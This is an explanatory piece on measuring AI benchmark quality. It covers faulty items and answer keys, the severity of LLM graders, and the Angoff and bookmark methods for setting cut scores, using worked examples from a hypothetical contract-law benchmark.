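Errors in benchmark questions and grading can be very common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of 202 text-only physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The grader had marked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 98 of them wrong. The reviewers blamed the benchmark for 86 of these results, the grader for 4 and the model for 8. After they removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score over four tries rose from 47% to 79%.

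The 79% is probably somewhat too high. A review of answers marked wrong misses questions where the model and a faulty key made the same mistake, so those questions stayed in and the model kept the points. A fairer review would also check a random sample of the answers marked correct. The developer would then have to rescore the human participants with the corrected key.

### Finding the faulty items

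Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so researchers use patterns in the answers to decide which to check first. On a sound test, people who get a question right should tend to do better on the rest of the test. If most of the weakest lawyers match the answer key on a question and most of the strongest don't, the key may be wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive this expectation from the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability θ minus the item's difficulty z:

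P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z))

Under this model, a more able test taker always has a better chance of answering an item correctly, so scores on any two items can't be negatively correlated across many test takers. Truong and colleagues calculated these correlations from language models' answers to nine benchmarks and had experts inspect the most suspicious items. Up to 84% of those items had clear flaws. Correcting flawed items can change rankings a lot. About 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K were invalid, and an earlier correction moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

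Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, make fewer assumptions. For each pair of items, they find the best prediction of one item's score from the other's, requiring that the predicted score never fall as the other score rises. They measure how much of the variation this prediction explains, and count the result as negative if the two items tend to move in opposite directions. Reviewers start with the items that have the lowest averages across all their pairs. The method ranked faulty items at or near the top on three AI benchmarks and two tests that people had taken.

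A reviewer can't tell from these statistics what is wrong with a question. Hardy and colleagues list four possibilities: a wrong key, faulty grading, an ambiguous question, or a question that tests something else. A question of the last kind may still be a good one. A few questions on shipping law, for example, might correlate badly with the rest of a contract-law test only because few lawyers know the subject. A developer who deleted every flagged question without reading it could remove a whole speciality from the test.

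### Strict and lenient graders

Open-ended work, such as a letter of advice to a client, has no answer key, so someone has to grade it. Severity is a grader's tendency to give lower marks than other graders would give the same work. If a strict partner marks the lawyers' letters and a lenient one marks the model's, the model may score higher only because its grader was more lenient.

Language models now do much of this grading, and they differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. On a second set of essays, in English, the automated graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay task, while two trained people differed by about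 1%.

The usual check for an automated grader, its correlation with human scores, would not have revealed this. All 12 had similar correlations on the Brazilian essays, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two graders rank essays similarly, so it stays the same if one of them takes 189 points off every essay.

A grader's severity matters most when there is a cut score. Sunkavalli set one at 600 points and found that a severe grader, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed many essays that would have passed under the human scores.

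| Nova Lite at a cut score of 600 | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 56% of all essays | 1% |
| After calibration on 100 essays | 10% | 16% |

Calibrating the grader means comparing its scores with human scores on 100 essays and adding the average difference to all its scores. This corrects its severity, but the grader still ranks essays differently than people do. Raising every score also lifts some weak essays over the cut score of 600. After calibration, 26% of the essays were still on the wrong side of it.

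The human scores came from practice websites and contain errors, which may account for some of the 26%. The English essays allow a better check because two trained people graded each one. On one task, the first person wrongly failed 4% of essays when judged against the second person's scores, while the uncalibrated automated graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86%. The 12 automated graders are older than today's strongest models, which may do better, but a developer would have to test that before relying on them.

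An update can also change a grader's severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who graded last year's model with the old version and this year's with the new one could mistake this difference for a decline in the model's performance. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. The smallest change, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays to detect. Averaging repeated grades from one version makes the scores more stable but doesn't change the grader's severity.

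For the contract-law letters, the safest design is to have the same graders mark the lawyers' and the model's work, in mixed order and without names. More specific marking criteria also help. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, replaces a single overall grade with pass-or-fail criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

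A letter about the buyer's email might earn 10 points for recognising a counter-offer and 5 for naming the client's remedies, and lose 5 for citing a repealed law. A letter that recognises the counter-offer but omits the remedies and cites the repealed law scores (10 − 5)/15, or 33%. A more lenient grader might decide that a vague sentence about compensation counts as naming the remedies, and give the same letter 67%. The two graders can see which criterion they disagree on, and the developer can rewrite it before anyone grades the remaining letters.

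## The Angoff method: judging items for a borderline person

Fair scoring lets the developer of the contract-law benchmark compare the lawyers with the model, but the developer still needs to know what score a competent practising lawyer should reach. In the Angoff method, a panel of judges estimates this score one item at a time. The judges imagine a borderline person, someone who only just meets the performance standard, and estimate the chance that this person would answer each item correctly. Those chances add up to the score the borderline person would get on average, which the panel recommends as the cut score.

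### Describing the borderline person

A judge who pictures a typical competent lawyer will set the cut score too high, because many competent lawyers are less able than the typical one. Zieky and Perie therefore tell judges to focus on the boundary, where it is hard to tell the weakest person who deserves to pass from the strongest who deserves to fail. The Council of Europe's manual for linking language exams to the CEFR similarly defines a borderline speaker at B1, the third level, as someone who has the abilities B1 requires but would lose the label if those abilities declined even slightly.

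The panel has to describe the borderline person before it rates any items. Otherwise one judge may picture a newly qualified lawyer and another a lawyer with ten years in practice, and their ratings will differ even if they agree about how hard the questions are. In a 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard concluded that the validity of the cut score depends on this description. Discussion makes judges agree more, but Shepard saw no way to remove the subjectivity.

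The American Board of Radiology, which certifies radiologists, uses panels of certified doctors as judges. In *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*, Babcock lists some typical statements from their descriptions of a borderline candidate. Such a candidate practises safely and does well with typical cases, but may struggle with rare ones, and may notice something is wrong without knowing exactly why. The weaknesses help the judges as much as the strengths, because they suggest which questions the candidate would miss.

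A panel for the contract-law benchmark might write that a borderline competent lawyer recognises a counter-offer when a buyer's email changes the delivery date and knows the usual remedies for late delivery. The same lawyer may overlook a counter-offer in the small print of an order form and would need to look up most rules on shipping. A judge could then give the email question a high probability and the order-form question a lower one.

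Some organisers ask each judge to think of a real person instead, such as a former trainee. This helps the judge keep the same person in mind through a long list of items. But the Council of Europe points out that the other judges don't know the trainee, so they can't discuss whether that person is on the borderline.

### From Angoff's footnote to the modern procedure

William Angoff, who had tested native speakers on TOEFL with Sharon a year earlier, described the method in passing in a 1971 chapter on test scales. According to the Council of Europe, the main text contained a simpler version. The judge decides whether the borderline person would answer each item correctly, and the number of yeses is the cut score. The version with probabilities appeared in a footnote, and Angoff credited it to Ledyard Tucker, a colleague at ETS.

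The yes-or-no version is easier for judges, and the radiologists' panels still use it. Impara and Plake (1997), in *Standard-Setting*, presented it as an alternative for judges who find probabilities difficult. But it can produce a badly inaccurate cut score. Suppose a borderline lawyer has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The lawyer will probably get each question right, so a careful judge says yes every time and arrives at a cut score of 100, even though real borderline lawyers would average 60. The yes-or-no version needs a test with some items that the borderline person can clearly answer and others that they clearly can't.

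Most panels now use a "modified" Angoff procedure, which adds discussion and data to the original idea. The details vary, but a typical version for the contract-law benchmark would go like this:

1. The developer recruits 10 to 15 judges, the number that Zieky and Perie recommend on the basis of earlier research.
2. The judges take the test themselves, agree on a description of the borderline lawyer, and practise rating a few sample questions.
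3. Each judge rates all 100 questions alone. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline lawyers and say how many would answer correctly.
4. The judges compare their ratings. Where they differ a lot, someone with a high rating and someone with a low one explain their reasons.
5. The organisers show the judges how real lawyers did on each question.
6. The judges rate the questions again, and nobody has to change a rating.
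7. The organisers add up each judge's final ratings and average the totals.

Judges should take the test without the answer key, then receive the key before they start rating. Zieky and Perie warn that questions look easier when the answer is printed beside them, which can push the cut score up. Taking the test first reminds judges how hard the questions are and helps the developer find faulty items. If several judges disagree with the key on the same question, the key may be wrong, and if one judge disagrees with it on many questions, that judge may not be qualified.

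### A worked example with five items

Three judges rate five of the contract-law questions.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Judge A thinks that a borderline lawyer would answer 3.1 of the five questions correctly on average. If p_ij is the probability that judge j gives for item i, and there are J judges, then

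cut score = (1/J) × Σ_j Σ_i p_ij

The inner sum adds up one judge's probabilities over the items, and the outer sum adds up the judges' totals. Here the cut score is (3.1 + 2.7 + 3.5)/3 = 3.1 items out of 5, or 62%.

The standard error measures how much this figure would typically vary if the developer recruited other judges of the same kind. The three totals have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√3 = 0.23 items, or 4.6 percentage points. With only three judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 82%, which is too wide to be useful. With twelve judges and the same standard deviation, it would run from about 57% to 67%.

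Judge B's rating of 0.2 for the last item may be too low. If the question has four options, blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a judge should rarely go lower. The rating could still be right if one of the wrong answers is especially tempting to a lawyer who half-remembers the rule.

An average is sensitive to extreme judges. If Judge C had misunderstood the task and rated every item 1.0, the average would rise from 3.1 to 3.6, while the median (the middle total) would stay at 3.1. For this reason, some organisers use the median or drop the highest and lowest totals before averaging. They should choose the rule before they see the ratings, so that nobody can suspect them of picking the result they prefer.

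Nobody can score 3.1 on five questions, so the developer also has to decide whether to require three correct answers or four. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give three. The Council of Europe advises rounding up if passing someone who should fail would do more harm than failing someone who should pass. On a 100-question test, the choice makes little difference.

Suppose a full panel rates the whole benchmark and also arrives at 62%, or 62 points out of 100. The model's 73 points are above this cut score. If practising lawyers average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, about 79% of them would pass. The judges should see that figure before they finish, because a cut score that failed most working lawyers would need a good explanation. A lawyer exactly on the borderline would pass about half the time, since luck moves anyone's score a few points up or down.

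The method also works for answers worth several points, such as a letter of advice. The judge imagines 100 borderline lawyers writing the letter and estimates how many would earn each score. If 45 would get no points, 35 would get one and 20 would get two, the average is (35 × 1 + 20 × 2)/100 = 0.75 points, which the judge adds to the total.

### Mapping English tests to the CEFR

ETS used the method to find which scores on its English tests correspond to CEFR levels. *Mapping Test Scores onto the Common European Framework* (Tannenbaum and Wylie, 2004) describes two panels of 21 experts who met in Utrecht. One worked on TOEFL and separate tests of speaking and writing. The other worked on TOEIC, a test of English for the workplace, and included people with experience in business language training. Each panel set cut scores for B1 and for C1, the second-highest level.

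Before the meeting, the experts read the relevant CEFR tables and noted what distinguishes a B1 learner from a C1 learner. At the meeting, small groups summarised the two levels for each skill, the whole panel revised the summaries, and the organisers left them on display while the judges worked.

The Council of Europe recommends a longer preparation of this kind, called familiarisation, which is expected to take about three hours. Judges receive the level descriptions cut into strips and put them back in order. They may also rate their own ability in foreign languages, or watch videos of learners and assign each learner a level before seeing the published one. These exercises show the organisers which judges need more training, since a judge who keeps confusing B1 with B2 can't reliably imagine a person on the border between them.

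The TOEFL judges then practised on questions from an earlier version of the test that more than 750,000 people had taken. After they discussed each question, the organisers told them what share of those people had answered it correctly and reminded them that the average test taker was not the borderline person. For the real ratings, the judges chose probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They then saw how their totals compared with the rest of the panel's, and the judges with the highest and lowest totals usually opened the discussion. Everyone could change their totals in a second round.

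| Test | Range of scores | Cut score for B1 | Cut score for C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL (paper version) | 310 to 677 | 457 | 560 |
| TOEIC | 10 to 990 | 550 | 880 |

Discussion changed the averages very little. On TOEIC's 200 items, the average for B1 went from 114 to 112 and for C1 from 166 to 167. The standard deviation of the judges' totals fell from 15.0 items to 9.5 for B1 but rose slightly for C1, from 6.6 to 7.1. The final B1 average has a standard error of 9.5/√21, or about two items. That probably understates how much a new panel's average would differ, because these judges had heard one another's arguments, so their second ratings were not independent.

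The rating scale may have made the C1 cut scores a little too low. A judge who was almost certain that a borderline C1 learner would answer an easy item correctly could write only 0.9. Even a judge who gave every TOEIC item 0.9 would have set a cut score of 180 out of 200, not far above the panel's 167. The Council of Europe warns that rounding probabilities to one decimal place distorts the result, especially near the ends of the scale.

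ETS sells the tests, which are more useful to universities and employers if their scores correspond to CEFR levels. On its page *Relating examinations to the CEFR*, the Council of Europe says it does not check the quality of such links, so readers depend on what the test maker publishes. Tannenbaum and Wylie published every judge's totals from both rounds, which at least lets outsiders see how much the judges disagreed.

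### How well judges estimate difficulty

The main objection to the Angoff method is that judges may not be able to make the predictions it requires. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, had 26 sixth-grade teachers predict how their 724 pupils would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers predicted the results of the whole group more accurately than those of the borderline pupils, but neither set of predictions was very accurate. This is worrying because the teachers knew their pupils, whereas a panel of lawyers has to predict the answers of a hypothetical person.

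The errors matter more when the judges share them. If one judge overestimates a question and another underestimates it, the errors partly cancel out in the average. But if all the judges rate every question five percentage points too high, the cut score rises from 62 to 67, and the share of practising lawyers who fail rises from about 21% to 38%. Recruiting more judges would not help. The standard error would not reveal the problem either, since it measures only how much the judges differ from one another.

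The Council of Europe describes one error that judges may well share, a reluctance to give very high or very low probabilities. Their ratings, and therefore the cut score, will then be too low on a test that is easy for the borderline person and too high on a hard one. The Council therefore advises against using one test to set cut scores for all six CEFR levels, because most of the items would be very hard for a beginner and very easy for an advanced learner.

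Defenders of the modified procedure can reply that judges see real results between rounds, so they no longer have to guess unaided. The Council of Europe suggests showing them how people with scores near the provisional cut score did on each item. For the contract-law benchmark, these might be the lawyers who scored between 57 and 67, since luck typically moves a score on a 100-question test by about five points. Only about eleven of the original forty lawyers would fall in that range, so the success rate on a single question would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The developer would therefore need to test many more lawyers near the borderline.

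Even with plenty of lawyers, these data can correct only some of the judges' errors. Lawyers who scored between 57 and 67 average about 62, so their success rates on the 100 questions add up to about 62. If every judge copied those rates, the cut score would stay at about 62, even if the first ratings had all been ten points too high. The judges would have learned which questions are hard for people who score about 62, but not whether 62 is the right cut score.

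The share of lawyers who would pass is better evidence about the overall level of the cut score. If a panel learns that its cut score would fail 60% of lawyers whom clients and colleagues consider competent, it has good reason to reconsider. But judges can also become stricter or more lenient just because they dislike the consequences. When such data cause a large shift, the Council of Europe recommends that the panel discuss the reasons and, if necessary, rate the items again.

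### The dispute over American achievement levels

The best-known dispute about the method concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils in the fourth, eighth and twelfth grades. In 1992 its governing board began reporting how many pupils reached each of three levels: basic, proficient and advanced. The board had used Angoff panels to set the cut scores.

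A year later, a panel of the National Academy of Education, a society of education researchers, advised the board to stop using the method and stop reporting the 1992 results by level. Robert Glaser, who had introduced the idea of criterion-referenced measurement, co-chaired the panel. Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993) carried out four field studies, each with more than 1,000 pupils, and concluded in *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* that the levels were "unreasonably high". Viadero (1993) reported in *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods* that the researchers compared the results with teachers' ratings, college admissions tests and other evidence. In all but one comparison, more pupils reached each level on the other measure than on NAEP.

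The researchers also found that the judges could not keep a consistent picture of the borderline pupil. Shepard told Viadero that the judges differed from one another almost as much as the pupils did on the whole test. This is a more serious criticism than the comparisons with other measures, because if judges picture very different pupils, it is hard to say whose performance their average describes. The comparisons are weaker evidence because teachers may rate their own pupils generously, and "advanced" on NAEP doesn't have to mean the same as a good grade in an Advanced Placement course.

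Mark Musick, who chaired the governing board, replied that setting standards is a matter of policy and informed judgement, not a "scientific search for 'truth'". The method's defenders also said the researchers had ignored supporting evidence, such as Kentucky's own tests, on which a similar share of pupils reached the levels.

Musick was right that no study can discover how much a proficient pupil ought to know. But Angoff judges also have to estimate how likely a borderline pupil is to get an item right, which is a factual question they can get wrong even when their policy is legitimate. For example, a board may reasonably decide that proficient pupils should be able to work with fractions. If its judges overestimate how often borderline pupils answer fraction questions correctly, the cut score will be higher than the board's policy requires.

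The National Research Council's *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999) reached a similar verdict to the 1993 panel, calling the process "fundamentally flawed". It cited Impara and Plake's study of teachers, and added that questions pupils answered in their own words led to higher cut scores than multiple-choice questions did. This counts strongly against the ratings, because a pupil's proficiency doesn't depend on the mix of questions in the test.

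The Council's main example was the 1996 science test. The judges' cut scores put almost no pupils at the advanced level, and the eighth-grade judges said they weren't confident that they shared a view of the levels. The governing board then looked at results from other tests and changed seven of the nine cut scores. It also commissioned new descriptions of what pupils at the new cut scores could do. Standard setting usually starts with the descriptions, but the board chose the numbers first and fitted the descriptions to them, so the descriptions no longer showed what pupils should know.

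The National Research Council acknowledged that no proven alternative existed, and listed several measurement specialists who had defended the levels. It also thought that even a doubtful cut score could be useful for tracking change, as long as it stayed the same. If 20% of pupils reach a level one year and 25% reach it four years later, pupils have probably improved, whether or not the level's name accurately describes what they can do. A benchmark developer could use a fixed cut score to track successive models in the same way.

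Congress allowed the board to use the levels only on a developmental basis until the commissioner of education statistics found them reasonable, valid and informative. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) still quoted a legal condition that the levels be used "on a trial basis". The levels had been in use for twenty-five years, and the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017), which the board was answering, had called for more work on their validity.

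### Language models as judges

If people find the ratings so difficult, language models might do better. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, 2026) compared ten faculty members at a medical school in Dubai with five language models, including versions of GPT and Claude. Both groups rated 120 multiple-choice questions from a second-year exam that 73 students took. The raters received the correct answers, training material on the method, and the students' earlier grades.

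| | Ten faculty members | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut score | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| Lowest and highest individual cut scores | 59.2% and 81.2% | 66.2% and 72.2% |
| Correlation with the share of students who answered correctly | 0.437 | 0.552 |

The models' average was almost the same as the faculty's, and the models disagreed with one another much less than the faculty did. Kassab subtracted an allowance for measurement error from each group's cut score, which gave 64.67% and 64.48%. On a 120-question exam, both require 78 correct answers, so the same 52 students passed under either one. The identical pass results are therefore no more evidence of agreement than the similar averages already were.

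The correlations suggest that the models were at least roughly as good as the faculty at telling easy questions from hard ones. Kassab did not test whether the difference between 0.552 and 0.437 was larger than chance would produce. The difficulty figures came from all 73 students, who averaged 74.6%, and not from the borderline students whose answers the judges were supposed to predict. As with the automated essay graders, adding ten points to every rating would have left the correlation unchanged but raised the cut score to 79%.

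The models' close agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kassab notes that they may have learned from similar data, and so may share the same mistakes. Each model rated the questions only once, so the study doesn't show how much its ratings would vary between runs. The students' grades may have pulled both groups towards the same answer. The faculty didn't discuss the exam questions as a group or do a second round of ratings. Doing so might have brought their totals closer together.

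Kassab recommends using models to assist human judges, not replace them. For the contract-law benchmark, a developer could collect ratings from several models and have the panel discuss the questions where these differ most from the lawyers' ratings. Letting models set the cut score alone would be harder to defend. A model that can easily answer a question may overestimate how many borderline lawyers can answer it, and the developer would be using AI to set the standard for AI. Someone also has to take responsibility for the policy decision about how much a competent lawyer should know.

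### Who should judge an AI benchmark

Zieky and Perie want judges who know both the subject and the people who take the test. For the contract-law benchmark, lawyers who supervise newly qualified colleagues would be good judges, because they regularly see what someone on the borderline gets right and wrong. A famous specialist may know the law better but have forgotten what others find difficult. The panel should also include lawyers from different kinds of practice, since shipping lawyers alone might expect everyone to know shipping law.

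The choice of panel can change the result. On the 1996 NAEP science test, judges who represented the general public set stricter standards than teachers and other educators. A benchmark developer might include some clients, since they bear the consequences of bad advice. The developer should then report the clients' and lawyers' totals separately so that readers can compare them. The developer's own employees should not be judges, because they have an interest in whether the model passes.

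To set a cut score for "expert" instead of "competent", the panel needs a new description of someone who only just counts as an expert. The ratings are also harder to get right, because such a person would answer most questions correctly. Suppose a borderline expert has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly. If the judges round this up to certainty, as the National Research Council feared NAEP judges might, the cut score rises from 95% to 100%, and an expert who misses one question fails. If the judges are reluctant to go above 90%, the cut score falls to 90%. An expert cut score therefore requires questions that borderline experts often get wrong, and many benchmarks may not have enough of them.

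Judges should not see any model's score before they finish. A judge who knows that the model scored 73 also knows that a cut score of 72 would let the developer announce success and that 74 would not, which may influence even a fair-minded judge. Zieky and Perie similarly recommend that, in methods where judges assess real people, those people's scores be hidden until the judging is over. The model's answers also reveal little about a borderline lawyer, because the model may fail questions that lawyers find easy and pass ones that they find hard.

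The developer can avoid the problem by publishing the cut score before running the model, since Angoff judges can rate the items before anyone has taken the test. If model scores are already public, the developer can leave them out of the judges' materials, ask each judge which scores they have seen, and publish their replies with the ratings.

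## The bookmark method: ordering items by difficulty

An Angoff judge has to estimate a borderline lawyer's chance of answering each of a hundred questions correctly, and the teachers in Impara and Plake's study did this poorly even for pupils they knew. In the bookmark method, the organisers use real people's answers to rank the questions by difficulty. They print them in a booklet from easiest to hardest, and each judge marks how far through it the borderline lawyer would get. To turn that mark into a cut score, the organisers need a statistical model that links a person's ability to a question's difficulty.

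### The Rasch model

The simplest such model is the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to look for faulty benchmark items. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960. With θ for a person's ability and b for an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

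Calibration means estimating each question's difficulty, b, from people's answers. A question that most lawyers get wrong receives a higher b than one that nearly all of them get right. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts choose one, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0.

The Rasch model ignores that some questions separate strong people from weak ones more sharply than others, and that people sometimes get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Many testing programmes therefore use models with two extra numbers for each question, one for each of these effects. The bookmark method works with either kind of model, but the Rasch model is easier to calculate by hand.

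### Placing the bookmark

*The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) reports that Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the method in 1996 in response to complaints about the Angoff method, and that 31 American states had used it by 2003. The booklet has one question per page. An answer worth several points, such as a letter of advice, appears once for each point, because earning two points is harder than earning one.

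A judge starts with the easiest question and asks whether the borderline lawyer would probably get it right. The probability that counts as "probably" is called the response probability, and the method's developers set it at 0.67. The judge continues until the answer is no, then marks the last question for which the answer was yes. (Some organisers have judges mark the next question instead, but still calculate the cut score from the one before it.) Zieky and Perie advise judges to read a little past the mark to check that they would also say no to the questions there.

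Judges usually work in three rounds. They first place their marks alone, then compare them in groups of five to seven. According to Lin, each judge puts everyone else's bookmarks in their own booklet so that the group can discuss the questions between the earliest and latest marks. Before the last round, the judges learn what share of test takers would reach each level. The final cut score is usually the median. The developers ask for at least 18 judges, more than Zieky and Perie's 10 to 15.

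The organisers convert a mark to an ability by solving the Rasch formula for θ:

θ = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP))

where b is the marked item's difficulty and RP is the response probability. They then add up the chances that a person of this ability would have on all the items, which gives the cut score.

Suppose the five contract-law questions that the Angoff judges rated have difficulties of −1.5, −0.8, 0, 0.6 and 1.5, and a judge marks the fourth. At a response probability of 0.67, the cut score on the ability scale is 0.6 + ln(0.67/0.33), or 1.31. At 0.50, the logarithm is zero, so the cut score is 0.60.

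| Item | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 1.31 | Chance of success at ability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 4 (marked) | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Cut score | | 3.74 of 5 (75%) | 3.13 of 5 (63%) |

A bookmark placed on the same question can give a cut score of 75% or 63%, depending on a convention that most readers of the result will never hear about. If the full benchmark gave the same percentages, the model that scored 73 would fail at the higher cut score and pass at the lower one. About 31% of practising lawyers would pass at the higher cut score, compared with about 76% at the lower one.

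The Angoff panel's cut score for these questions was 62%, and its average ratings (0.87, 0.77, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.33) are close to the chances in the last column. The Angoff judges were therefore picturing a lawyer with an ability of about 0.6. A bookmark judge who marks the fourth question at 0.67 is either picturing a more able lawyer than they were or has not thought carefully about what 0.67 means.

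### Do judges move the mark?

In principle, the response probability shouldn't affect the cut score. Judges should place the bookmark further into the booklet if test-takers need only a one-in-two chance of answering an item correctly, rather than two in three. But each item also corresponds to a lower ability level at the lower probability, so the two differences should cancel out.

A committee of the National Research Council tested this in July 2004, while setting levels for a survey of American adults' literacy. As the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes, the committee divided 42 specialists in adult education among nine tables. Three tables used a response probability of 80%, three used 67% and three used 50%. Each table worked on two of the survey's three parts, which covered prose, documents such as timetables, and everyday arithmetic. These were the results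 for the "intermediate" level:

| | 80% | 67% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose: median mark (39 items) | 20 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Prose: adults below the cut score | 56% | 44% | 48% |
| Documents: median mark (71 items) | 43.5 | 51 | 54 |
| Documents: adults below the cut score | 44% | 38% | 19% |
| Arithmetic: median mark (42 items) | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| Arithmetic: adults below the cut score | 89% | 68% | 52% |

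Judges who use a lower response probability should place their marks later in the booklet. On documents they did, but not by the right amount. On arithmetic, the judges who used 50% marked an earlier item than those who used 80%. As a result, either about half of American adults or nearly nine in ten fell below the intermediate level in arithmetic, depending on which probability the judges used. Across the whole experiment, chance could generally explain the differences between the marks but not the differences between the cut scores.

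The experiment was small, with only eight to ten judges working on each part at each response probability. They sat at two tables where they heard one another's arguments, so one persuasive judge could have moved a median. Many of the judges also understood the idea when asked directly, as 27 of the 37 who answered a follow-up question said they would have moved their marks in the right direction under a different instruction. However, the cut score depends on how far judges move their marks, which is harder to know than the direction.

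Later experiments support this conclusion. Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (*The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, 2019) randomly assigned experts to use a response probability of 0.67 or 0.80, and the two groups set substantially different cut scores. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (*An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, 2017) varied the difficulty of the booklet. The cut scores changed with the booklet, although a judge with a fixed idea of the borderline person should arrive at the same ability whichever questions the booklet contains.

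One possible explanation is that judges are partly marking a position, such as two thirds of the way through the questions. That would produce both results, because the position stays the same when the response probability or the questions change. It would be a serious problem for AI benchmarks, whose developers tend to choose hard questions. If a judge always stopped two thirds of the way through, a harder test would raise the ability required of a "competent" lawyer.

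The literacy committee decided that its results did not discredit the method. It had chosen and trained the judges carefully, and it quoted the developers' argument that a judge's misunderstanding of the response probability does not invalidate a cut score, just as a reader's misunderstanding of the statistics does not invalidate a test score. The comparison is weak because a judge's misunderstanding, unlike a reader's, changes the score.

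### Why two chances in three?

If judges don't adjust enough, whoever chooses the response probability partly sets the standard. The usual choice is 0.67, which supporters defend on both mathematical and practical grounds.

The mathematical argument is based on information, which measures how precisely an answer locates a person on the ability scale. Under the Rasch model, an item's information is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, and it is greatest at P = 0.5. Supporters count only the share that belongs to a correct answer, P × P(1 − P), which is greatest at P = 2/3. Lin reports that if people can guess correctly with probability c, the maximum is at P = (c + 2)/3, or 0.75 for a question with four options. Supporters leave out guessing because they want judges to consider what a person knows.

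*Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* disputes this reasoning, which supporters often use to answer the experiments. Even if the mathematics is right, it shows where a correct answer is most informative, not how reliably a lawyer should recognise a counter-offer, which is a policy decision. Settling on 0.67 also does not make the judges better at applying it.

The practical argument for 67% is that two chances in three is easier to imagine than, say, 57.3%. The literacy judges also found 50% hard to apply, perhaps because "as likely as not" is an odd description of mastery. The literacy survey had originally used 80%, which many educators associate with mastery. The committee thought such a strict figure suited licensing exams, where it matters that each person has mastered the material, and chose 67% for a survey that gives nobody an individual result. Its experiment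 had not shown 50%, 67% or 80% to be better than the others.

For an AI benchmark, the developer should choose the response probability before the judges meet, and also report the cut scores that the same marks would give at other values. At 0.80, for example, the mark on the fourth contract-law question gives 84%. Reporting 63%, 75% and 84% together shows readers how much the cut score depends on the choice of response probability.

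### Gaps between items

Even a judge who understands the response probability perfectly may be unable to express the intended standard, because no question has the right difficulty. For example, suppose a judge pictures a lawyer with an ability of 0.6. With a response probability of 0.50, the judge marks the fourth question, and the cut score is 63%. With 0.67, the lawyer's 65% chance of answering the third question correctly is just too low, so the judge marks the second. This implies an ability of −0.8 + 0.71, or −0.09, and the cut score falls to 49%.

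The booklet would need an item with a difficulty of −0.11 to keep the cut score at 63%, but it has none between −0.8 and 0. The cut score therefore changes even though the judge has made no mistake and has not changed standards. A cut score based on the last mastered item can only be right or too low, because the borderline person's true ability may lie anywhere between that item and the next.

A longer booklet usually has smaller gaps between questions. If 100 questions were spread evenly from −2 to 2, they would be 0.04 apart, a gap that changes the cut score by less than one percentage point. But adding questions helps only if they fall near the cut score, and nobody knows exactly where that will be until the judges have finished.

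The Rasch model keeps the questions in the same order whatever the response probability, because changing that probability moves every question by the same amount. In models where some questions separate people more sharply than others, the order can change. Lin cites a comparison of response probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 in which the orderings correlated at between 0.93 and 0.99. Those correlations are high, but two questions that swap places near the bookmark can still affect the cut score.

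### Judges who dispute the order

The order of questions in the booklet comes from test takers' answers, and judges often disagree with it. When Alaska set standards for its high-school graduation exam, 15% of the judges rejected the ordering to some degree. Discussing why one question is harder than another can help, but it doesn't always resolve the disagreement.

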